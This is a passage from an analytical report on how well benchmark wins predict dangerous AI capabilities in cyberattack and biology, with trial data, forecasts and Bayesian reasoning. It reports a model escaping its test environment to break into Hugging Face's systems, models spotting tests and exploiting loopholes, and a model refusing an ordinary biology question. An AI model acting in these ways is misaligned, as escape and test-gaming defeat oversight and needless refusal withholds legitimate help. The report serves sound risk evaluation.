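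Later models' scores depended heavily on the software tested. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in one widely used program, but OpenAI reported only 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws discovered in the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. Either way, someone who saw only the 100% score would have badly overestimated the model's ability to attack up-to-date software.

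Irregular is a company that evaluates AI models' security risks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes company tests that required models to discover previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels, like human impressions of difficulty elsewhere, are only a rough guide to which challenges a model can solve. It solved none of the challenges at the top level, which is a real limit. Below that level, though, scores doubled on the medium challenges and more than doubled on the others within one generation of models.

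OpenAI had to judge Astra's cyber risk before most of this evidence existed. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still unreleased, because of strong results in preliminary tests. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower. The Zero Energy results four months later fit this distinction between the two models well, which gives some support to using small tests as an alarm.

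### More recorded flaws and slow repairs

If AI made hacking easier, the first sign might be a rise in the number of known software flaws. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in the standard public register by 13 November 2026. By another count, there were 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of what the firm was seeing to searches that used AI. Only 442 entries, about 0.5%, came from Anthropic's work, so the increase depended on many people using many tools and very little on the model that had received the most attention.

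The increase was also recent. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, counted 57,883 entries in the first eight months of the year, or about 7,200 a month. A comparable count reached 97,664 by mid-November, which implies roughly 16,000 a month from September onward. Part of the long-term growth is unrelated to AI, because more organisations can now add entries to the register.

VulnCheck found that attackers use a steady 1.4% of these flaws, and Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported a similar figure in July for flaws that AI had found. Because the total doubled, a constant 1.4% would mean that the number of flaws attackers use also doubled, from about 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. The number of attacks is a better measure of danger than the share or number of flaws used, since attackers can use one old flaw in thousands of break-ins.

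Software companies responded quickly. In early November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, noted that large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But a fix protects only the people who install it. In the first week of September 2026, sensors whose data appear on Zero Day Clock recorded attackers trying to exploit a flaw that had been public since 2017, probably because some organisations had still not installed the fix.

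### Attacks in the real world

Some real incidents came close to what the ranges simulate. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber defence, lists three. In late 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that attackers had run almost entirely with AI. In July 2026 a model escaped its test environment and used flaws it had discovered itself to break into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country.

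The Hugging Face case raises a concern about testing in general, because the test itself led to a real intrusion. It also differed from most such cases. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests that summer, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most got in by basic means.

Attacks in general did not rise immediately. In June the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform hacking in months, not years. By late September, attacks had still not increased to match the record number of repairs. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported the same of exploited flaws on 3 November. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks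 since September.

The two November statements may both be right, because criminals can launch more attacks without exploiting more kinds of flaw. Victims' reports may also have taken weeks to reach the agency. With such a delay, a government that waits for a confirmed rise in attacks before changing its policy will respond some time after the rise begins.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. They combined software designed for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, and the NCSC thought the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker lacked. AI let them work faster, more cheaply and more persistently. Mythos Preview's scores on expert puzzles were therefore a poor guide to how this harm would begin. A better guide would have been the price and availability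 of models that could do the easy puzzles, combined with the number of organisations that had neglected basic security.

### What the puzzles predicted

Models that had solved short, separate puzzles went on to complete simulated attacks and exploit real software using the same general method, so Zhang and colleagues were right to treat the puzzles as a useful proxy. But forecasters who used puzzle scores to predict dates expected progress to come later than it did. Forecasters underestimated Cybench scores by 20 points, and the institute's first estimate of the doubling time was too long. This error was nearly the reverse of the one in 1954, when a small success led Dostert to expect too much too soon.

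Puzzle scores could not predict how defenders would respond, because the puzzles contain no defenders. Even in Epoch AI's index, only one of the benchmarks explicitly tests defence. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker whose AI agent crashes a server may lose an hour's work, but a hospital whose defensive agent does the same may have to turn patients away. How much damage AI-assisted attacks do will depend on how quickly organisations like hospitals can install software fixes and trust automatic defences, which puzzle scores do not measure.

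## Biology, from question sets to laboratory work, 2024 to 2026

A language model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, but making a biological weapon still requires laboratory work. A person may get good advice from a model and be unable to act on it, so a test of the model's biological knowledge covers only part of the danger. In 2025, models began to beat specialists on written tests of practical biology. That summer, researchers ran a large trial to find out whether such models help beginners do laboratory work.

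### Better answers than the specialists

Jon Laurent and colleagues at the research organisation FutureHouse released LAB-Bench in 2024. It has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions about biology tasks done at a desk, such as finding facts in papers, reading figures, correcting written procedures and working with DNA sequences. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio published in April 2025, is closer to laboratory work. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virus experiments, and the answers are hard to find on the web.

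Virologists answered questions from their own specialties and could use the internet, but not AI or colleagues. They averaged about 22%. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, higher than 94% of them.

The scoring may exaggerate this gap. Each question offers a list of statements, and a respondent gets the point only by marking all the true ones and none of the false ones. If every question had six statements and each judgement were independent, someone who judged 78% of statements correctly would score 22.5%, and someone who judged 87% correctly would score about 43%. A modest advantage on each statement can therefore nearly double the score. The result was still remarkable, since the questions were meant to require practical experience.

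Many people worried that AI could soon give an untrained person the help of an expert virologist. A co-author of the later laboratory trial explained in a commentary for METR that companies had relied on models' below-expert scores as evidence that the risk was low. Once models scored above experts, the same tests could no longer rule the risk out, though they didn't show it was high either.

Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level in May 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites as one factor the company's own trials, in which AI gave novices notable help with planning how to acquire a biological weapon. OpenAI raised its biological risk rating the same year. Both companies also added automatic filters to block dangerous answers. They took these steps before any large trial had measured what novices could do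 in a laboratory.

Such filters can also block legitimate questions. *Asking open models about molecular biology*, a September 2026 post on a researcher's blog (bede.im, 2026), described putting a question about preparing patient samples to six models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The other five answered, including four open-weight models, which anyone can download. A molecular biologist scored the answers from two of the open-weight models at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. This was a single question, but it illustrates how a filter can hold up ordinary research while someone with bad intentions uses another model.

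### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the laboratory trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience and could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' biosecurity filters were off.

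The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. Three core tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher success rate.

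There were some signs that AI helped with individual tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants kept cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant overall, but it was among people who attended at least 35 sessions. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group did better on all of them except the final step of the DNA task.

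Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. AI probably gave these novices modest help, but seldom enough for them to finish.

### Novices at a computer

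In 2025, Zhang and colleagues gave novices many of the same models but kept the tasks on a screen. Participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for participants with AI as for those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with AI.

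On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, compared with 22.2% for experts. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. But models working alone often scored higher than novices using AI. On LAB-Bench, a model alone scored 60.5%, while novices with AI scored 42.2%.

Only ten people, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered the study's written questions, and another 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds did the programming tasks. In an exception to the general pattern, the AI group scored lower than the group without AI on a long virology problem, 53.4% against 58.2%. Both groups had received the key research paper for this problem, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed AI's advantage. If so, much of AI's help on other tasks came from finding information. The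 researchers also accidentally left out part of the problem's instructions, so the result is weak evidence on its own.

Together, the two studies directly check predictive validity. Written tests correctly predicted that novices with AI would do much better on written tests, but they were a poor guide to who would finish the laboratory work.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the laboratory results before they were known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues give the median forecasts for the share of each group that would complete the core tasks.

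| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 participants would have finished, and a result as low as four would have been almost impossible. The trial therefore refuted the typical forecast, though it was too small to show whether AI helped slightly.

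The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, mainly because they expected beginners to do well without AI. Their medians imply that AI would raise success by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. People who have done a task for years may forget how hard it was to learn. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups could also be partly chance.

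Here forecasters overestimated how well people using AI would do, whereas in most of their other recent errors, including those on tests of mathematics and hacking, they underestimated AI.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that human activity, whether an accident or an attack, would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the results, and the median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The small drop was reasonable because the trial covered only one route to an outbreak.

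The forecasters gave a median risk of 0.7% when asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was only 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that benchmark scores have tended to exceed such forecasts.

### Why AI helped so little

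The most popular explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills people learn by watching and doing. This fits the finding that participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. But specialists had expected keeping cells alive to be hard because it requires such skills, and more than half of the participants without AI managed it.

The details of the DNA task weaken the explanation further. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which is a computational problem. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 went on to make the right product, which looked like a failure of hands-on skill.

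Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the chat records and laboratory notebooks. Many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate from the original count. The models had often given wrong advice.

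If all 60 people who ordered materials had received correct advice and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished this task instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues come from SecureBio, which created the Virology Capabilities Test, and from the research organisation RAND, so some of them have an interest in whether model knowledge matters. Still, the notebooks are good evidence that much of the failure happened before hand skills mattered.

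Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The trial's result was therefore out of date by the time many people read it. It is uncertain how much better participants would do in a repeat of the trial, since they would still need to complete the other two core tasks.

Novices also used the models poorly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to ask about. A beginner may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas the experts who wrote the test questions included all the right terms. But people who used the models more were no more likely to keep cells alive, so more practice with AI might not have helped much. The AI group became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models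 were helping, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. By contrast, METR's programmers had continued to believe that AI was helping them even when it slowed them down.

The small number of successes weakens every explanation of the trial's result. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It was good evidence against AI having a very large effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate effect.

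Machines may also take over some of the handwork. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that language models could write valid instructions, with the right steps, for a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA. By November, Claude Opus 5.5 was writing and running the programs for robots and instruments in *LabApprentice* (2026), though people still designed the experiments and did the bench work. Neither study involved novices, and someone would need access to the equipment, but both studies make it less safe to assume that hand skills will always be a barrier.

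### Help for people with training

Some critics think novices are the wrong people to study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had trained scientists among its members and still failed. Scientists like these may lack only a few pieces of knowledge, which AI might supply.

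Novices far outnumber experts, so a tool that helped novices even slightly could add more possible attackers than one that helped experts. But this doesn't settle which group to test first. If trained people benefit from models too weak to help novices, a trial with them would give earlier warning, and waiting until novices succeed would leave little time to respond.

The evidence on experts mostly concerns plans and designs. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although graders considered none of the plans fully workable. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 suggested changes that made a routine laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. Professionals carried out those changes, which is a very different situation from a novice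 working alone.

The most striking expert-level result came on 24 November 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described proteins that general-purpose models had designed through reasoning and computer code. Until then, scientists had mostly used specialised biology models trained on protein data. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five targets, and 35 of the 322 tested in the laboratory (10.9%) did so, with at least one success for each target.

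The original paper on RFdiffusion, a leading specialised model, had reported 19%. Nobody ran the two side by side, so the comparison is rough. Specialised models also supplied the chemical sequences for GPT-6.2's designs and selected which designs to test, so the result is only partly due to GPT-6.2. In a second experiment, the GPT-6 models rewrote parts of existing antibodies and similar proteins. Of 182 redesigned small antibodies, 128 (70%) attached to their targets, as did 179 of 272 fragments of medical antibodies (66%). Starting from a protein that already works is easier, which probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments.

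These experiments show that a general model has reached useful results in a field that until recently needed a purpose-built tool. The 2025 novice trial alone gave little reason to expect this. The experiments measured the models' designs and had no comparison group of scientists working without the models, so they are not evidence of uplift.

Models are less good at deciding what to do in the laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, tested AI agents on choosing the next step at 20 decision points from real laboratory records. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their answers after a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge. The criteria were based on what the laboratory decided, so a reasonable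 alternative may have lost points. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found a similar pattern among working scientists, who use AI a great deal but get less help from it with experiments.

### Trials as a check on question sets

Newer question sets are designed to be closer to laboratory practice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because older tests used tidy figures chosen for publication. Yet *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning DNA work, acknowledges that it does not measure whether a model improves laboratory results, which only a trial can show.

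*BioTIER* (2026) argues that such trials are too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace tests of the models themselves. The METR commentary disagrees about the expense. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and models overtake many question sets within months. The commentary agrees that the trials are slow, since four people worked on this one for more than a year and four new leading models came out while it was running.

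Later trials have so far added little evidence. The company Reflection tested its Beam model before release by having novices with non-technical backgrounds write a plan for reconstructing a virus. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the trial was small, covered one virus and did not produce statistically significant results. The trial compared Beam with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available, so equal results could mean that both models helped a great deal. Reflection's laboratory trials of more capable models were still at an early stage.

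METR's commentary proposes running large trials about every six months and testing each model in between with question sets. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, the company can tighten its filters. That works only for models the company still controls, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

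## Tests for reading a small benchmark win as evidence of danger

A company that relies on question sets between laboratory trials must decide what each new high score means. People have faced similar decisions since 1954. The table compares thirteen small successes by what people forecast, what happened, how long it took, and whether the same method produced the later result.

| Small success | Forecast | What happened | Lag | Same method? |
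|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation with six rules, 1954 | Useful translation in 3 to 5 years | Free translation between many languages, 2006 | 52 years | No |
| 38 textbook theorems, 1956 | Important new theorem by 1967 | Robbins conjecture, 1996, or unit distance result, 2026 | 40 or 70 years | Partly in 1996, no in 2026 |
| Passable amateur chess, 1957 | World champion by 1967 | Deep Blue, 1997 | 40 years | Mostly |
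| Perceptron tells left from right, 1958 | Reading and writing in a year, recognising people later | Networks match people in a photograph contest, 2015 | 57 years | Partly |
| Backgammon by self-play, early 1990s | Chess and Go would probably be harder | AlphaZero masters both, 2017 | About 25 years | Mostly |
| Street race on an air base, 2007 | Self-driving cars common by 2020 | Driverless taxis in part of Phoenix, 2020 | 13 years | Partly |
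| Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Help for doctors, no date | IBM agrees to sell most of its health data business, 2022 | Not reached by Watson | No |
| AlexNet recognises photographs, 2012 | Its features would serve other tasks | They did, 2013 | 1 year | Yes |
| GPT-2 writes fluently but summarises badly, 2019 | Error would keep falling as models grew | ChatGPT, 2022 | Under 4 years | Mostly |
| 50% on a school-contest benchmark, 2022 | Journal-level theorems in 2037 | Journal-level theorems, 2026 | 4 years | Mostly |
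| AI agents beat experts at two-hour research problems, 2024 | AI speeds up a leading company's progress by half by early 2026 | METR's estimates imply about 70% by October 2026 | 2 years | Yes |
| Short hacking puzzles, 2024 | 62% on the puzzles by the end of 2025 | 82%, then a complete simulated attack on a company, April 2026 | 20 months | Yes |
| Models beat virologists on a written test, 2025 | 27% of novices with AI finish the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% without AI | Not reached so far | Not yet known |

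The lags depend partly on the choice of endpoint. The translation lag is 52 years if the endpoint is free translation between many languages, but only 16 if it is rough output for intelligence analysts. Chess search and self-play were sound methods from the beginning, but they took about 40 and 25 years, respectively, because they needed far more computation than anyone had.

### Why credentials are a poor guide

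*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives a good reason to judge the evidence rather than the forecaster, even though judging the forecaster would be easier. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop were about as well qualified to forecast AI as anyone alive, and they had broken their plan into sensible parts. Dreyfus was an outsider with no technical background. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that, by any reasonable standard of the time, the Dartmouth forecast should have been more reliable, but Dreyfus's turned out to be much more accurate.

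A review of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from 1950 to 2012 found that experts' dates were spread about as widely as everyone else's, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years, excluding predictions beyond 2100. Over a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the year in which they were made.

Armstrong and colleagues explain this with earlier research, which found that experts do well at repeated tasks that they can break into parts and that give quick feedback. Someone who forecasts next year's benchmark score learns the answer within a year and can try again, while someone who forecasts the arrival of a machine that nobody has built may never find out. Armstrong and colleagues also found that forecasts from an explicit model, even one that simply extended a trend, were better than forecasts from intuition alone.

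### Six tests from the cases up to 2023

The six tests below are based on the cases up to 2023. They are new to this report, and nobody has validated them. They use only information that people could have had at the time of the success.

- **Does the score rise steadily with a resource that is still growing?** The translation program of 1954 ran at one size, so it gave no trend. Chess ratings and language-model losses had long records, and people kept buying the computing power behind them.
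- **Is the method general, or did somebody fit it to the demonstration?** Garvin designed codes for particular sentences. Sarma and colleagues describe a modern case in which Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard. It differed substantially from the version the company released.
- **Does the success hold on fresh and harder tasks?** AlexNet's features worked on new collections of pictures. The Atari agent could hardly play once somebody moved the paddle.
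- **Has anybody tried the step that separates the toy from the real task?** For translation, this step was text that nobody had prepared. For driving it was streets with pedestrians, and for Watson it was patients.
- **Is the reliability shown near the reliability needed?** The minivan that steered itself 98.2% of the way across the United States still needed a person to steer for 52 miles.
- **Can a program check attempts cheaply?** Backgammon has rules that settle who won. A car maker has to drive millions of miles to learn whether a change made its cars safer.

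An approach is more likely to work eventually if its results have improved steadily, its method is general and its outputs are easy to check. If a step is still untried or the system isn't reliable enough, work remains, but we can't tell from this how long it will take.

A trend can also stop. Armstrong and colleagues suggest asking whether the trend would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. The growth of computing power does well on this test, because it continued through several changes of technology. A rise in scores that depended on one company's training trick would do badly.

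The tests give a misleading result for at least one of the cases they are based on. In 1958 the perceptron had a general method but met almost none of the other tests. Someone using them would have correctly predicted that there would be no reading machine within a year, but might also have advised against funding the line of research that later worked. Failing most of the tests is therefore a much better reason to doubt that a capability will arrive soon than to dismiss the method.

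### The tests on four later fields

As a partial check on the tests, the table applies them to mathematics, AI research, cyberattack and biology, each at the time of its small success.

| Test | Mathematics, 2022 | AI research, 2024 | Cyberattack, 2024 | Biology, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise with a growing resource | Doubtful, since size alone had helped little | Probably | Probably | Probably |
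| General method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Holds on fresh and harder tasks | Not on much harder ones | Only up to about two hours | No unaided success on puzzles that took people over 11 minutes | Yes, on hard-to-find written questions |
| Separating step tried | No | No | No | No |
| Enough reliability | Yes, because one correct proof is enough | Partly | No | No |
| Cheap checking | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
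| What followed | Journal-level theorems within 4 years | A measured speed-up within 2 years | A full simulated attack within 20 months | No detectable uplift in the one large trial |

The test that worked best was whether results are easy to check. It is the only test that clearly separates biology from the three fields where progress came quickly. With only four fields, this could be a coincidence, but ease of checking also helps explain why AI succeeded at Go before driving.

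The other tests would have been seriously wrong in some cases. The trend test would have failed badly in mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues extended a trend and projected that 40% on the MATH benchmark was far out of reach, but Google's Minerva passed that score little more than a year later.

Nobody had tried the step separating the benchmark win from the dangerous capability in any of the four fields, yet models took it within four years in three of them. A planner who assumed that an untried step was far off would have been wrong in those three. The test on harder tasks was also falsely reassuring about cyberattack.

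None of the six tests covers who will use a model. The attackers behind the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 did not need the best models, so a test of what the best models could do measured the wrong thing. The test based on how easily results can be checked also failed, though less seriously, for protein design. Confirming that a protein attaches to its target takes laboratory work, but general-purpose models still produced proteins that did.

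Armstrong and colleagues distinguish grind, where more work reliably brings the goal closer, from insight, where progress needs a new idea that nobody can schedule. In 2014, their example of a problem needing insight was the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved it in November 2026, and the proof assistant Lean checked every step. Easy checking may make it possible to solve some problems by grind even though they seem to need insight. If so, predicted dates for such problems are even less certain than they look, and people should allow for earlier ones.

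### From a win to a probability

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will have a certain dangerous capability within two years, and a model then does well on a related benchmark. How much the official should change that estimate depends on how much more likely that result is if the capability will arrive within two years than if it won't.

If the chance that the danger is near was 20% before the win, the odds were 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the win is three times as likely when the danger is near as when it isn't, the odds become 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and the probability becomes 0.75/1.75, or 43%. If the win is only 1.2 times as likely, the odds become 0.3 and the probability 23%. A ratio near 1.2 is reasonable for a benchmark that every new model passes. The ratio should be higher for a result that does well on the six tests, though there are far too few cases to put a number on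 each test.

Several wins are easy to overcount when the benchmarks measure nearly the same thing, because the first win makes the others likely. Three independent wins, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise the official's estimate from 20% to 87%. If the benchmarks overlap and the ratios are instead 3, 1.2 and 1.1, the estimate rises only to about 50%.

Two models with the same score on single steps can differ widely in how often they finish a long task, depending on how well they recover from mistakes. A model that succeeds at 95% of single steps will complete a chain of 32 independent steps only 0.95³² = 19% of the time. If it notices each failure and gets a second try, its success rate per step rises to 99.75% and it completes the chain 92% of the time. Small differences in the score also matter, since a model that succeeds at 99% of steps will finish 72% of the time without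 any second tries.

Small samples also make models look more reliable than the evidence warrants. If a model solves all six of the longest tasks in a cyber test, and the tasks count as independent trials, its true success rate could still be as low as 61%, because a model with that rate would solve all six about 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 95% takes 59 successes in a row, and showing that it is at least 99% takes 299. Repeated attempts at one puzzle aren't independent trials of a general skill, so the real uncertainty is often larger.

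### What benchmarks have in common

How much a second win adds depends on how far benchmarks overlap. Three studies from 2026 measured this in different ways.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compares how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models and labels each benchmark by the concept it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. If the labels are meaningful, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. The paper excludes eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems. Among the rest, capability benchmarks with different labels often agreed on rankings as closely as those with the same label. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently.

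In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format, such as multiple choice or marking by an AI judge, predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as testing the same concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

A benchmark's name can mislead readers about what it measures. In a typical question from one popular bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be biased or may just reason badly, and scores on this test agreed better with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A virology test could have a similar flaw if it partly measured skill at marking every true statement in a list. The study that compared the bias and reasoning scores covered only tasks with a single question and answer,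 so it is weaker evidence about tests in which AI agents work through many steps.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026 that covered 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. (One model at two effort settings counts as two configurations.) The main analysis used only the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

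Zhu used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. A single factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation. Release date explained about half the differences between models on that factor, so a high score is largely a sign that a model is new. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu set in advance.

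The benchmarks were not completely redundant. A model's average on the other eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in an economic score, and three factors explained 81%. This small improvement disappeared with a different family of statistical methods, which fitted less well overall. Every score came from the leaderboard, so the study doesn't show how well any of them predicts performance at a real job. Zhu also cites a review of 445 benchmarks, only 53.4% of which came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to.

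The commonsense study by Gevers and Daelemans tested whether four benchmarks predicted results on other tasks better after faulty questions were removed or reworded. The repairs did not consistently improve the predictions. The three best models on a commonsense benchmark were rarely the three best on another task, and models moved by an average of six places in rankings of 23. After the researchers controlled for model size, model family and more general scores, no single correlation remained statistically significant. With so few models, the study could easily have missed a modest correlation, and all the models were older and freely downloadable.

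These studies suggest that most additional wins are weak evidence of danger. If a new model has just topped a reasoning benchmark, a record on a multiple-choice biology test is roughly what we should expect, so it adds little. A different kind of evidence, such as a trial with people or an attack on a network that nobody prepared for the test, should change an estimate more.

### Why a failed benchmark is weak evidence of safety

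A failure on a hard test is weaker evidence against near-term danger than a win is for it, because failure is common even when danger is near. A model that fails today may have a successor that passes within a year. Suppose that 80% of models fail a certain hard test when the danger is less than two years away, and 98% fail it when the danger is further off. The official who began with a 20% estimate that the danger was that close should lower it only to 17% after a failure.

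Scores also tend to stay low for a while and then rise quickly. If a score starts at 2% (odds of 1 to 49) and the odds double every three months, it is still under 8% after six months, and many people would call the benchmark safely out of reach. The score reaches 50% after 17 months and 98% after 34. The best scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath rose considerably faster than in this example, although corrections to the test account for part of the rise.

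A low success rate can be enough for an attacker. A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts has an 82% chance of failing all ten attempts in a small test. But an attacker who can run it 200 times and see immediately when it works has a 98% chance of at least one success. A failure is more reassuring in biology, where attackers get fewer attempts because each one can take weeks and materials run out.

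Testers may also fail to bring out what a model can do. For example, Minerva did much better on MATH when Google took the most common of many answers instead of a single attempt. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish tests from ordinary use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A failure is most convincing as evidence that a model lacks a capability when skilled testers have tried hard to make it succeed, with plenty of computation, and it has not come close even on partial steps.

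### Biased cases, hindsight and shorter lags

Famous cases are a poor sample. People remember the 1954 demonstration because its forecast failed publicly, and TD-Gammon because its method later succeeded. Thousands of other small successes led to no recorded forecast, so the table cannot show how often a small success leads to a large one.

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* makes a similar complaint about debates over long-range forecasting, in which supporters list forecasts that look prescient and skeptics list embarrassing ones. Vague wording and missing probabilities hampered its own attempt to assess forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Whether that came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Dostert's forecast of translation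 in "important" fields is vague in the same way.

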